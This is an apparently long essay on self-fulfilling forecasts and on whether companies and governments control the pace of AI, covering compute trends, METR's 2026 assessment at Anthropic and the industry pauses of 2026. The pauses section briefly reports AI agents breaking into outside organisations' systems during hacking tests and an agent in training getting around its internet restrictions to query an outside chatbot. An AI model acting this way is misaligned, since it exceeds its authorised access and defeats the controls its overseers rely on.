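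Belief in Moore's law also couldn't remove the obstacles to keeping up with it. In 1997 Moore pointed out that engineers were reaching sizes at which the atomic structure of materials mattered. Problems they had once solved "relatively casually" now took teams of people with doctorates. Intel was spending about $2.5 billion a year on research, up from $1.9 billion the year before, and a single factory could cost more than that. Moore saw no shortage of capital, and for a long time he was right. But Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process, planned for about 2016, didn't reach volume production until 2019, even though the company had plenty of money and strong reason to believe in Moore's law. A self-fulfilling forecast works by increasing effort, so it stops working when more effort no longer produces the predicted result.

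### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first satellites. In December, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). They later lowered their estimates, but the new figures were still far too high.

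Their most influential projection came in February 1960, in the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. It projected how many ICBMs the Soviets would have on launchers, and the head of Air Force intelligence dissented with higher numbers for later years. The table compares both projections with the actual numbers from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA.

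| | Actual number | Board's projection | Air Force's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the lowest figure for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The range of 140 to 200 reflected the agencies' disagreement about how much effort the Soviets would make. The Army and Navy expected about 140, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200. The range didn't allow for all of them being wrong in the same direction. Unlike hurricane forecasters, the agencies had no long record of past errors to base a range on.

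The agencies had little direct evidence. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash one. Because the tests continued, the agencies still expected the Soviets to deploy the missile in large numbers. They later worked out that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few, because the missile was so cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller one.

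Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. He claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers for missile production and deployment. They included the numbers because they thought the threat was too serious to leave out.

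The public debate made the forecast worse. As the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains, before 1960 the intelligence agencies had projected how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians compared this with how many the United States planned to build. The projection assumed maximum Soviet effort, but people took it as a forecast of what would happen. When the agencies switched to estimating what the Soviets would probably build, and the numbers fell, senators demanded to know why the CIA had changed the basis of its estimates. Air Force intelligence had an institutional interest in high estimates, and John F. Kennedy, running for president in 1960, had a political one.

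The National Park Service says that spy-plane photographs had by then proved that the Soviet force was weak, and that the government couldn't publish them without revealing its methods. The secret estimates suggest that the government was less certain. In April 1960 one group of analysts reported that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site, but the agencies left their projections largely unchanged.

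Soon after taking office, Kennedy tripled the rate at which the United States built submarines for Polaris missiles and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. In September 1961, the United States Intelligence Board's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* used much better evidence to correct the agencies' error. It put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963, while the Air Force still predicted about 250. The actual number was 91. The United States continued its build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning.

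His admission is fairly good evidence that the projections enlarged the build-up. The CIA says its estimates contributed to the missile-gap crisis but didn't cause it, and blames the shock of the Soviet launches and the public comparison with American plans. The CIA had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, because both Polaris and Minuteman were under way before Kennedy took office, and any candidate might have promised more missiles after the Soviet satellites.

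The American response to the forecast can't explain why the Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961, because they had made their decision about two years before the estimate came out. The forecast's failure therefore doesn't show that it was self-defeating. In the long run, it may have been self-fulfilling. In the speech that the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which a heavy American missile defence would lead the Soviets to build more missiles to cancel it out. American missiles could have had a similar effect. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, although it had other reasons to build them, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

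The February 1960 estimate considered such reactions. It warned that a Soviet crash programme would tend to provoke American countermeasures, and advised readers to review the figures for later years if circumstances changed. It also assumed that the United States would carry out its existing military programmes, but its readers then changed those programmes.

### Report 9

Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9 on 16 March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading through Europe and the United States. They simulated how people infect one another at home, school, work and elsewhere. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything in response, a case they described as unlikely.

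They also projected what would happen under several policies. If Britain isolated people with symptoms, quarantined their households and kept the over-70s away from others, deaths would fall by about half, but patients would still need roughly eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. If the whole population kept its distance and schools closed as well, total deaths in Britain over two years could range from several thousand to a few tens of thousands, depending on how infectious the virus was and how soon the government acted. The measures would have to be in force most of the time until there was a vaccine.

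On the day Report 9 came out, the British government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. The White House issued its own distancing guidelines on 16 March, and Donald Trump later cited the figure of 2.2 million to defend them. The timing makes it likely that the report influenced both governments. But British officials had seen earlier versions of the modelling, the public had seen pictures of Italian hospitals, and many people were staying at home before any order. Britain would surely have locked down without the report, though perhaps some days later, a delay that would have mattered because infections were doubling in less than a week.

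The modellers' figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would react to the epidemic. Nearly everybody did, so the figure's accuracy can't be judged against the actual death toll. By March 2022, Covid-19 was on the death certificates of somewhat under 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, and some critics wrongly took the difference as proof that the modellers had been wildly wrong. Defenders of the lockdowns would also be wrong to credit the government with saving the difference of more than 300,000 lives. Some of those people survived because they or their neighbours were careful without being told to be, and others because they were vaccinated.

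A fairer test uses the forecasts whose conditions did occur. Shortly after the lockdown began, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. More than 40,000 people died in the first wave alone. Later that year, Ken Rice and colleagues reran the Imperial model and reported in the *British Medical Journal* that it would have forecast the first wave well if each early case had infected about 3.5 other people, instead of the 2.0 to 2.6 that Ferguson's group had assumed. The forecasts that can be checked were therefore too optimistic. The same error would have made the group's projection for an unchecked epidemic too low, at least in how quickly people died, although that projection became famous as an exaggeration.

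### Climate scenarios

Climate scientists separate human decisions from the climate's physical response to them. Future emissions depend on population, technology and law, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, treats them as scenarios. It assigned no probabilities to the scenarios it published in 2000. Researchers use climate models to project the warming under a given scenario, with an uncertainty range.

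Conditional projections suit climate because publishing one can alter the temperature only by altering emissions, which the projection already specifies. This is very close to the condition that Boeken and colleagues found for a conditional forecast to remain valid after it is published.

Leaving out the probabilities was more controversial. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely each scenario is, and that they will guess if experts don't tell them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices and so can't have probabilities of the kind used in natural science. Their argument is better for a government choosing its own emissions, but Schneider's is better for an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, because the engineer can't control global emissions.

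The history of a pathway called RCP8.5 suggests that Schneider's worry was justified. Keywan Riahi and colleagues described it in 2011 as a future without climate policy, in which 12 billion people burn enormous amounts of coal. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 was the highest of four pathways that climate modellers shared, at about the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios. Riahi's group called it a relatively conservative version of business as usual. Many later studies simply called it business as usual, and newspapers reported their results as what would happen if the world carried on as it was.

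Researchers had some understandable reasons for using RCP8.5. The two lowest pathways plainly involved climate policy, and even the third led towards stabilisation, so those who wanted a no-policy comparison tended to choose RCP8.5. High emissions also produce large effects, which are easier to distinguish from natural variation, and actual emissions had been following the top of the range.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, and that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming instead of nearly 5°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year because total emissions since 2005 had matched it closely and it remained useful for planning to mid-century. Both can be right, since most of the implausible coal use comes after that. In 2021 the IPCC considered such high emissions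 unlikely.

There is only poor evidence that RCP8.5 was a self-defeating forecast, one that frightened governments into subsidising solar power and so failed to come true. Climate science in general influenced policy, but RCP8.5 was an unlikely path from the beginning, and the world could have ended up below it without anybody reacting to it. Hausfather and Peters feared the reverse effect, that exaggerating the default outcome would make the problem look hopeless and discourage people from trying. Their fear is reasonable, since voters in Westwood and colleagues' experiment abstained when they saw long odds, but nobody has measured this effect for climate policy.

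### A central bank predicting itself

By the end of 2008 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, had cut its interest rate almost to zero. It could hardly cut further, but it could still influence expectations of future rates. A two-year loan costs roughly the average of the short-term rates lenders expect over those two years. If they expect 0% in the first year and 2% in the second, the loan costs about 1% a year. If the Fed convinces them that the rate will stay at 0% for both years, the loan gets cheaper today.

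In August 2011 the Federal Reserve announced that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low interest rates "at least through mid-2013". *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans, Fisher and Justiniano, 2012) distinguishes Delphic announcements, which forecast the economy and the bank's likely actions, from Odyssean ones, which commit the bank to a future action. The names refer to the oracle at Delphi and to Odysseus, who committed himself in advance by having his sailors tie him to the mast.

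The two readings can have opposite effects. Someone who takes the statement as Delphic learns that the central bank expects two more bad years, and may put off buying a house or hiring anyone, which would help make the forecast true. Someone who takes it as Odyssean learns that borrowing will stay cheap even if the economy recovers early, and may spend more now, which would bring the recovery sooner. But the promise is hard to believe, because the bank will be tempted to raise rates to control inflation once the economy recovers.

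Campbell and colleagues looked at bond prices in the short period around the Federal Reserve's announcements. Little else is likely to move the market in that time, so this is the best evidence of causation in any of the five cases. The announcements clearly changed the interest rates investors expected. But when an announcement pointed to higher rates than expected, private forecasters tended to predict lower unemployment, although higher rates should increase it. They seem to have taken the news as a sign that the Federal Reserve was confident about the economy, which is a Delphic reading.

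In 2012 the Federal Reserve twice extended the period over which it expected to keep its interest rate near zero, first to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. In December it replaced dates with conditions similar to ones Evans had been advocating. The rate would stay near zero at least while unemployment was above 6.5%, as long as the bank expected inflation of no more than 2.5%. Investors could now judge for themselves whether a delay in raising rates reflected a weaker economy or a greater willingness by the bank to keep rates low.

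Attaching conditions to a forecast doesn't help if people forget them. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said it wouldn't raise interest rates until inflation was firmly within its target range, which it didn't expect before 2024. Inflation rose much faster than the bank had predicted, and it raised rates in May 2022. The bank said it had broken no promise. But many Australians had heard only "2024" and taken out large mortgages, and the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, later apologised to people who had acted on the bank's statements and regretted it.

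### Why some forecasts hurried things along and others held them back

Chipmakers and American defence planners reacted to their forecasts by building faster, because each stood to lose if a rival got ahead. People in Britain facing Covid-19 had no rival to beat, so a higher forecast made them more cautious. In the theory of consistent forecasts, the first response is a race and the second is an alarm. Rivalry can also weaken an alarm. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, which is one reason projections of warming have changed behaviour less than projections of Covid-19 deaths did.

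Rivalry doesn't determine whether a forecast comes true, though, because the people who react to it may not control the outcome. Moore's readers made the chips he was forecasting, so their extra effort sustained his curve until physical limits and cost slowed it. Kennedy could order American missiles, but the forecast concerned Soviet ones, and his orders could only give the Soviets a reason to build them later. The Federal Reserve had the most control because it set the rate it was predicting, so people needed to know whether it was predicting or promising. They need to know the same about an AI laboratory that publishes a date for its next system.

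For the central bank, stating the assumption could change the direction of the forecast's effect. In the other cases, it mostly affected whether people drew the right conclusion afterwards, and only if they noticed the assumption. The missile estimate, Report 9 and RCP8.5 all came with written assumptions, but the numbers reached far more people than the assumptions did. Report 9 was more useful to ministers than to the public, largely because ministers had the other projections in front of them and could see how much depended on what they did, while most other people heard only one number.

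## Trend data: how far institutions set the pace of AI

Chipmakers kept to Moore's curve by deciding to spend more, but only as long as the money kept producing smaller components. AI companies similarly decide how much computing power ("compute") to buy, how many researchers to hire and when to release a model, but they can't decide whether a new training method will work or how much a model will improve when trained with ten times the compute. The abdication argument assumes that decisions largely determine how AI develops, and trend data allow a rough test of that assumption.

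### What companies decide and what they discover

Spending is the institutional decision that most plainly affects the pace of AI. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. Their boards could have approved less, but they were also responding to demand. Benjamin Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, though Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Revenue pays for chips, so this year's budget depends partly on how well last year's research turned out.

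Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Spending growth of 77% can't account for all of that, so the rest has to come from better chips, longer training runs and giving one model a larger share of a company's chips. Companies can't lengthen runs or enlarge that share forever.

Efficiency is harder to classify, because companies choose to look for gains but finding them depends on what works. Epoch's researchers also found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

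Companies also decide when to release their models, and the timing affects the trend that outsiders measure. Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its usual method, described in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, plots each model that beat all earlier ones when it came out, so a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. Epoch therefore tried three other methods, including one that removes this effect by drawing a line between successive record-holders, and its main conclusions held under all four. None of the four can include models that companies have not released.

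### How much time a compute freeze would buy

Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". A hundredfold gain in effective compute should improve a model as much as using a hundred times the compute with the old methods, but it doesn't make the model a hundred times as capable.

If training compute grows *c*-fold a year and efficiency grows *a*-fold, the number of years needed for a hundredfold gain is

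T = ln 100 / (ln c + ln a)

Here are the results for fivefold growth in compute and for a freeze, in which *c* is 1.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute grows fivefold | Compute frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.35 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |

On these figures, institutions could slow AI a good deal by refusing to buy more compute, but they couldn't stop it. A freeze would delay AI less if efficiency were improving faster.

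The formula treats compute and efficiency as independent, which is misleading. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. If a freeze left them so short of chips that efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the hundredfold gain would take 6.6 years instead of 4.2. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers who couldn't train larger ones might never find them. In turn, better algorithms make better products, which bring in money for more chips.

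In *AI Engineer Code 2025*, a talk about METR's time horizons, Becker (2025) considered a much tighter connection, in which AI capabilities grow in proportion to the growth of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved in 2028, all later progress would take twice as long, so an AI able to do month-long tasks would arrive four years later instead of two. A complete freeze on compute growth would stop progress. The actual effect is probably somewhere between this and the table, which is a wide range for a government deciding whether a freeze is worthwhile.

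### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Efficiency could also grow faster because AI is doing some of the research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up research there, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staff numbers, the use of AI and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

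METR's main public measurement relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

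Outsiders couldn't have seen all of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times shortly before. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he puts progress at only about 1.4 times the old rate. METR gets the same number when it includes models from every developer. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may tune its models to the benchmarks less than they do. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris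 replies to Ord that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. That's a fair reply, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom does research by itself. In informal polls, those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster employees don't speed up the whole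 company by the same amount.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. If he's right, a single company can affect its rivals' pace by choosing what to keep secret.

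### How much of the speed-up Anthropic chose

If AI causes most of the acceleration, people may have less control over it, depending on what else the acceleration requires.

In the growth calculation, compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold in a year, so effective compute grows 15-fold. At twice the speed, it would grow 225-fold (15 × 15) in a year. If compute still grew only fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold, which is about 3.5 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses somewhat different assumptions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and gets 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

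She then asks how much faster the researchers must think, type and read. In her simple model, their labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, so if only labour increases, progress rises with its square root. To make efficiency improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to speed up the researchers' work four- to ninefold. Faster researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold.

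Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't also speed up its purchases of compute for research. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that it probably did, since a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy the compute to test them. He uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

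software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if research compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. When both grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI accounts for less than that after allowing for METR's other causes, and Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

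This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use compute that never goes into training the final model. It matters for the premise that institutions choose the pace, because companies buy research compute and governments could limit it. Anthropic also chose to use AI for research, though it couldn't decide how well that would work.

### Nine minutes at Google

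METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to grade. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam instead used data on what researchers at OpenAI and Google ask AI to do. He found that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes in the Google data and 16 minutes in the OpenAI data. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

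Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the Epoch index are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, which works out at roughly six to nine hours. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as the people whose work METR measures. Even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times as high as the companies' figures. Naam also found that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap was widening.

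The slow growth is harder to interpret than the gap. Researchers choose which tasks to give AI, and they may well give a better model tasks that are harder but would take a person the same amount of time. If so, AI could improve quite a lot without becoming more reliable on tasks of a given length.

Naam's findings and METR's can both be right. A researcher whose assistant fails at one short task in five can still get more work done if she can spot the failures quickly. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly used AI in this way. So Naam's data are stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do research without people than against a doubling of Anthropic's pace. But the data come from other companies, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable figures.

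### If AI improves itself

Suppose METR is right about the pace and the whole speed-up comes from better algorithms. If efficiency improves 45-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes about 10 months when training compute grows fivefold a year and about 15 months when it doesn't grow. Freezing training compute would then delay the gain by only four or five months, compared with two and a half years when efficiency tripled annually. A government that planned to control AI by limiting the size of training runs would have lost most of its influence.

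An institution could limit research compute instead of training runs. In Greenblatt's model, cutting research compute by 90% would slow software progress by about 65%. The speed-up therefore shifts the institution's decision from the largest training runs to the experiments behind them, which are smaller, more numerous, and probably harder for an inspector to tell apart from ordinary business.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into steps: a better model does more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces a better model. Davidson was surprised by how much labour recent models added. He thinks METR's result rules out the view that a shortage of compute would prevent even a doubling of speed, but the shortage might still matter later, especially if some algorithms emerge only at larger scales. He therefore moved strongly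 towards earlier automation of research, as several other forecasters did, but only moderately towards an explosion in which AI keeps accelerating with no extra compute.

People could still interrupt this loop. Anthropic could stop using its models for research tomorrow, but it would lose perhaps half its pace, much more than it would have lost a year earlier. People would also have less time to decide. Rodriguez points out that if each new model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to check that it's safe before it helps build the next.

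### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The table combines their announcements with reports from Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

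| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
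| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given |

These decisions show that a company can stop while its rivals carry on, but the August pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. The companies paused to repair particular faults and intended to continue afterwards.

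The September pause was broader. It came after an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI would resume work once safeguards improved, rather than on a set date. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model protects the public from it but doesn't by itself slow research, since a company can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one, as Anthropic was doing.

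None of these was a deliberate slowdown of the whole field. The employees' July letter gave political support to such a slowdown but did not commit any company to stopping a training run.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic could carry out part of his proposal alone, and it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The other part required companies, and then countries, to agree on the pace of progress. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, but this didn't bind them to any particular speed.

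METR was already inside Anthropic when Amodei's essay came out, and in October it found that the company was still moving about twice as fast as before. Amodei hadn't promised to slow down alone, but his essay can't count as evidence that Anthropic's decisions had slowed AI.

### Measuring the pace

Companies that agree to slow down need to agree on what to measure. Anthropic's safety policy contains one possible standard, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated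 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company added only that it was evaluating the implications.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than METR's margin of error, yet it determines whether Anthropic has reached the threshold it set for itself. The result therefore depends heavily on who does the measuring, because a company that would rather not reach its threshold can usually find a defensible way to calculate a slightly lower number.

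Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. This measure is closer to what worries people about AI improving itself, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can verify compute more easily because chips and electricity are hard to hide, although training compute has become a poorer guide to progress as algorithms improve.

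*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that almost all the evidence about automated AI research comes from information that companies choose to release. Recent transparency laws don't focus on automated AI research. Governments could require companies to report measures of it, including for unreleased models, without first deciding whether to slow AI development.

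The American government has shown little interest in limiting the pace of AI. According to the Associated Press, Donald Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would have internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These steps could eventually help the two countries reach an agreement on pace, but they don't include one.

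### Races and restraint

The laboratories argue that none of them can slow AI down alone, and part of the argument is arithmetic. Unless others follow its example, a laboratory that pauses can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose that lead is three months. If the laboratory pauses for two months, the most advanced AI arrives two months later than it would have. If it pauses for a year, the delay is still only three months, because the rival will have caught up by then and continued. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this limit, since the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

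A company that pauses may also lose revenue, staff and influence over what happens next. If it's more careful than its rivals, AI could arrive slightly later but be less safe. The same reasoning applies between countries.

In 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, answered this argument in an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed valuable technologies that people had restrained, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about half a million people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued genetically modifying humans, even though doing so might make them more competitive, and Grace noted that they held back without explicitly coordinating.

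She also questioned whether AI is a race. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser. If advanced AI is likely to kill everyone no matter who builds it, winning is worth little, and a country that understood this would have no reason to hurry just because its rival did.

Her examples show that people sometimes hold back a profitable technology, but they are weaker evidence that people could hold back AI. Nobody makes hundreds of billions of dollars from human cloning, and a country without it doesn't fall behind its enemies in a few months. Restraint was less reliable where military advantage was at stake. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

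The closest parallel on her list may be genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where they agreed on conditions for resuming. That pause lasted longer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's in August and covered a whole field. But the scientists worked mostly with public money, and hardly any had investors waiting for returns.

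### What a company, a state and a coalition can decide

A company decides on its own training, releases, research compute and secrecy. It can refuse to build something dangerous, and if it is ahead of its competitors, it can delay the most advanced AI by up to the length of its lead. But a single company has little control over the field's pace beyond the next few months.

The United States has far more control, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all American. A law that applied to all of them would end the race between them, which no company can do alone. Congress could limit research compute, as Tadepalli's result would favour, or require the disclosures that CSET describes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see METR's full report. The government can't decide how fast Chinese laboratories go, but it can make their work harder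 by restricting chip exports.

A coalition that included both countries could set limits for nearly everyone with enough chips to compete, but it would still control the inputs more easily than the results. If efficiency kept tripling each year, the coalition would have to cut permitted training compute by two-thirds annually to keep effective compute constant. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the annual cut would have to be five-sixths. The coalition could slow those gains by also restricting research compute, but it would have to set the limits before anyone knew what the experiments would find.

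## Surveys, panels and models: what published forecasts assume about decisions

A government considering a limit on compute would want to know how long the limit would delay advanced AI. It would need at least two forecasts, one with the limit and one without. Most published AI forecasts give a single date, and the forecasters mention their assumptions about companies' and governments' decisions only briefly, if at all.

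### What the forecasters asked

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in leading AI venues. It asks when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives a median of 2042. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released, but published them only in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

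In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which covers the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report dates that assume "science continues undisrupted". A world war would violate this assumption, but it is less clear whether a treaty limiting training runs would. Respondents who think a treaty would violate it should ignore that possibility, while others should allow for a treaty and give a later date. The median may therefore mix answers to two different questions.

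The choice of milestone affects forecasts even more. AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for when machines could do every task. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May. The survey counts a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before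 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, half of 80%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panelists are thus predicting what other panelists will say. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute had presented an earlier result of 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, then reworded it after a critic known as titotal objected. The average expert had actually expected 23% of panelists to say that a rapid scenario fitted best. If every expert were certain of that share, the probability of a majority saying so would be zero.

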